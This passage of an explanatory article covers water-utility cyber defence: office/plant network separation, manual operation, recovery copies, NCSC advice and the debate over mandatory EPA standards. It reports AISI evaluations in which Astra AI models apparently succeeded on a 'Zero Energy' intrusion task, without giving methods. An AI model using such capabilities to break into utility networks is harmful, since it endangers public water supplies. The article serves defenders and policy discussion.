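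Separating the office and plant networks protects the plant from an intruder who is already inside the office network. Someone who steals a billing clerk's password should find no route from the billing system to the pumps. The strictest version uses a device that is physically able to send data only out of the plant, so managers can still see readings from their desks. Ordinary firewalls cost less but depend on correct settings, and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggests that a capable agent can find a mistake the builders missed. Separation also would not have kept Colonial Pipeline running, since the company shut the pipeline down itself.

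How long a utility can rely on manual operation depends on how many staff it has. Three people might run a small town's valves and pumps by hand for a weekend, but probably not for a month. They also need to have practised, ideally at night with the screens switched off.

Recovery takes similar preparation. A utility can keep a spare controller and offline copies of its controllers' programs and correct settings, and rehearse installing them. The copies would be particularly useful against an attack like the second wave in July, when intruders quietly changed settings.

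### The NCSC's advice of 1 December

After AISI published the Astra results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks and treat analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. It also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

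The agency's first priority is internet-facing systems. It says organisations should disconnect anything that does not need to be online, move many of the remaining systems behind a secure login, monitor them continuously and patch them within hours. Its second priority is old systems. If an organisation cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the agency says it should plan to replace or remove that system, and meanwhile assume that an intruder may already be inside. The third priority covers everything else, including stronger logins, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

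Patching within hours is realistic for a company with its own security team, but most organisations would have to patch many times faster than the 43-day median. For a small utility, the advice to disconnect exposed devices is far more useful, because disconnecting a device once takes less work than patching it within hours every time for the next ten years.

### Whether to make standards mandatory

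All of this is voluntary for most US water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, has no clear legal power to impose broad cyber security rules. It can require many utilities to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and it can act on a critical weakness in an emergency. In 2023 it tried to go further by telling states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of water utilities. Several states sued, two associations of water utilities joined them, and the EPA withdrew the policy that October.

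The utilities objected that the EPA had bypassed the normal process for making rules, that state water inspectors were not trained to judge cybersecurity, and that small systems could not afford the work. The objection about inspectors is strong because a poor inspection can leave an operator with false confidence. The American Water Works Association has proposed mandatory standards that utilities would help write under the EPA's supervision, much as the electricity industry helps write standards for the high-voltage grid.

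After the July attacks, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would set stricter requirements for some water systems than for others and provide $600 million a year. Spread evenly over roughly 50,000 systems, that is about $12,000 each per year, enough for some equipment and outside help but not for an employee. In their CyberScoop opinion article, the three specialists argue that the Texas pilot does not address the underlying causes, and they want stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Meanwhile, some states are writing their own rules.

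A single patching deadline would be a bad rule, because some plants could meet it only by risking the supply. A ban on factory-set passwords and on controllers that anyone on the internet can reach would be easier to justify. Both requirements are cheap, and an inspector can check them without understanding the whole plant. They would also stop the kind of attack an inexperienced group is most likely to try. But Congress would have to pass a law, and the EPA would then have to write the rules. If the recent lead time holds, open-weight models able to solve Zero Energy will arrive by the summer of 2027, probably before any utility has to comply.
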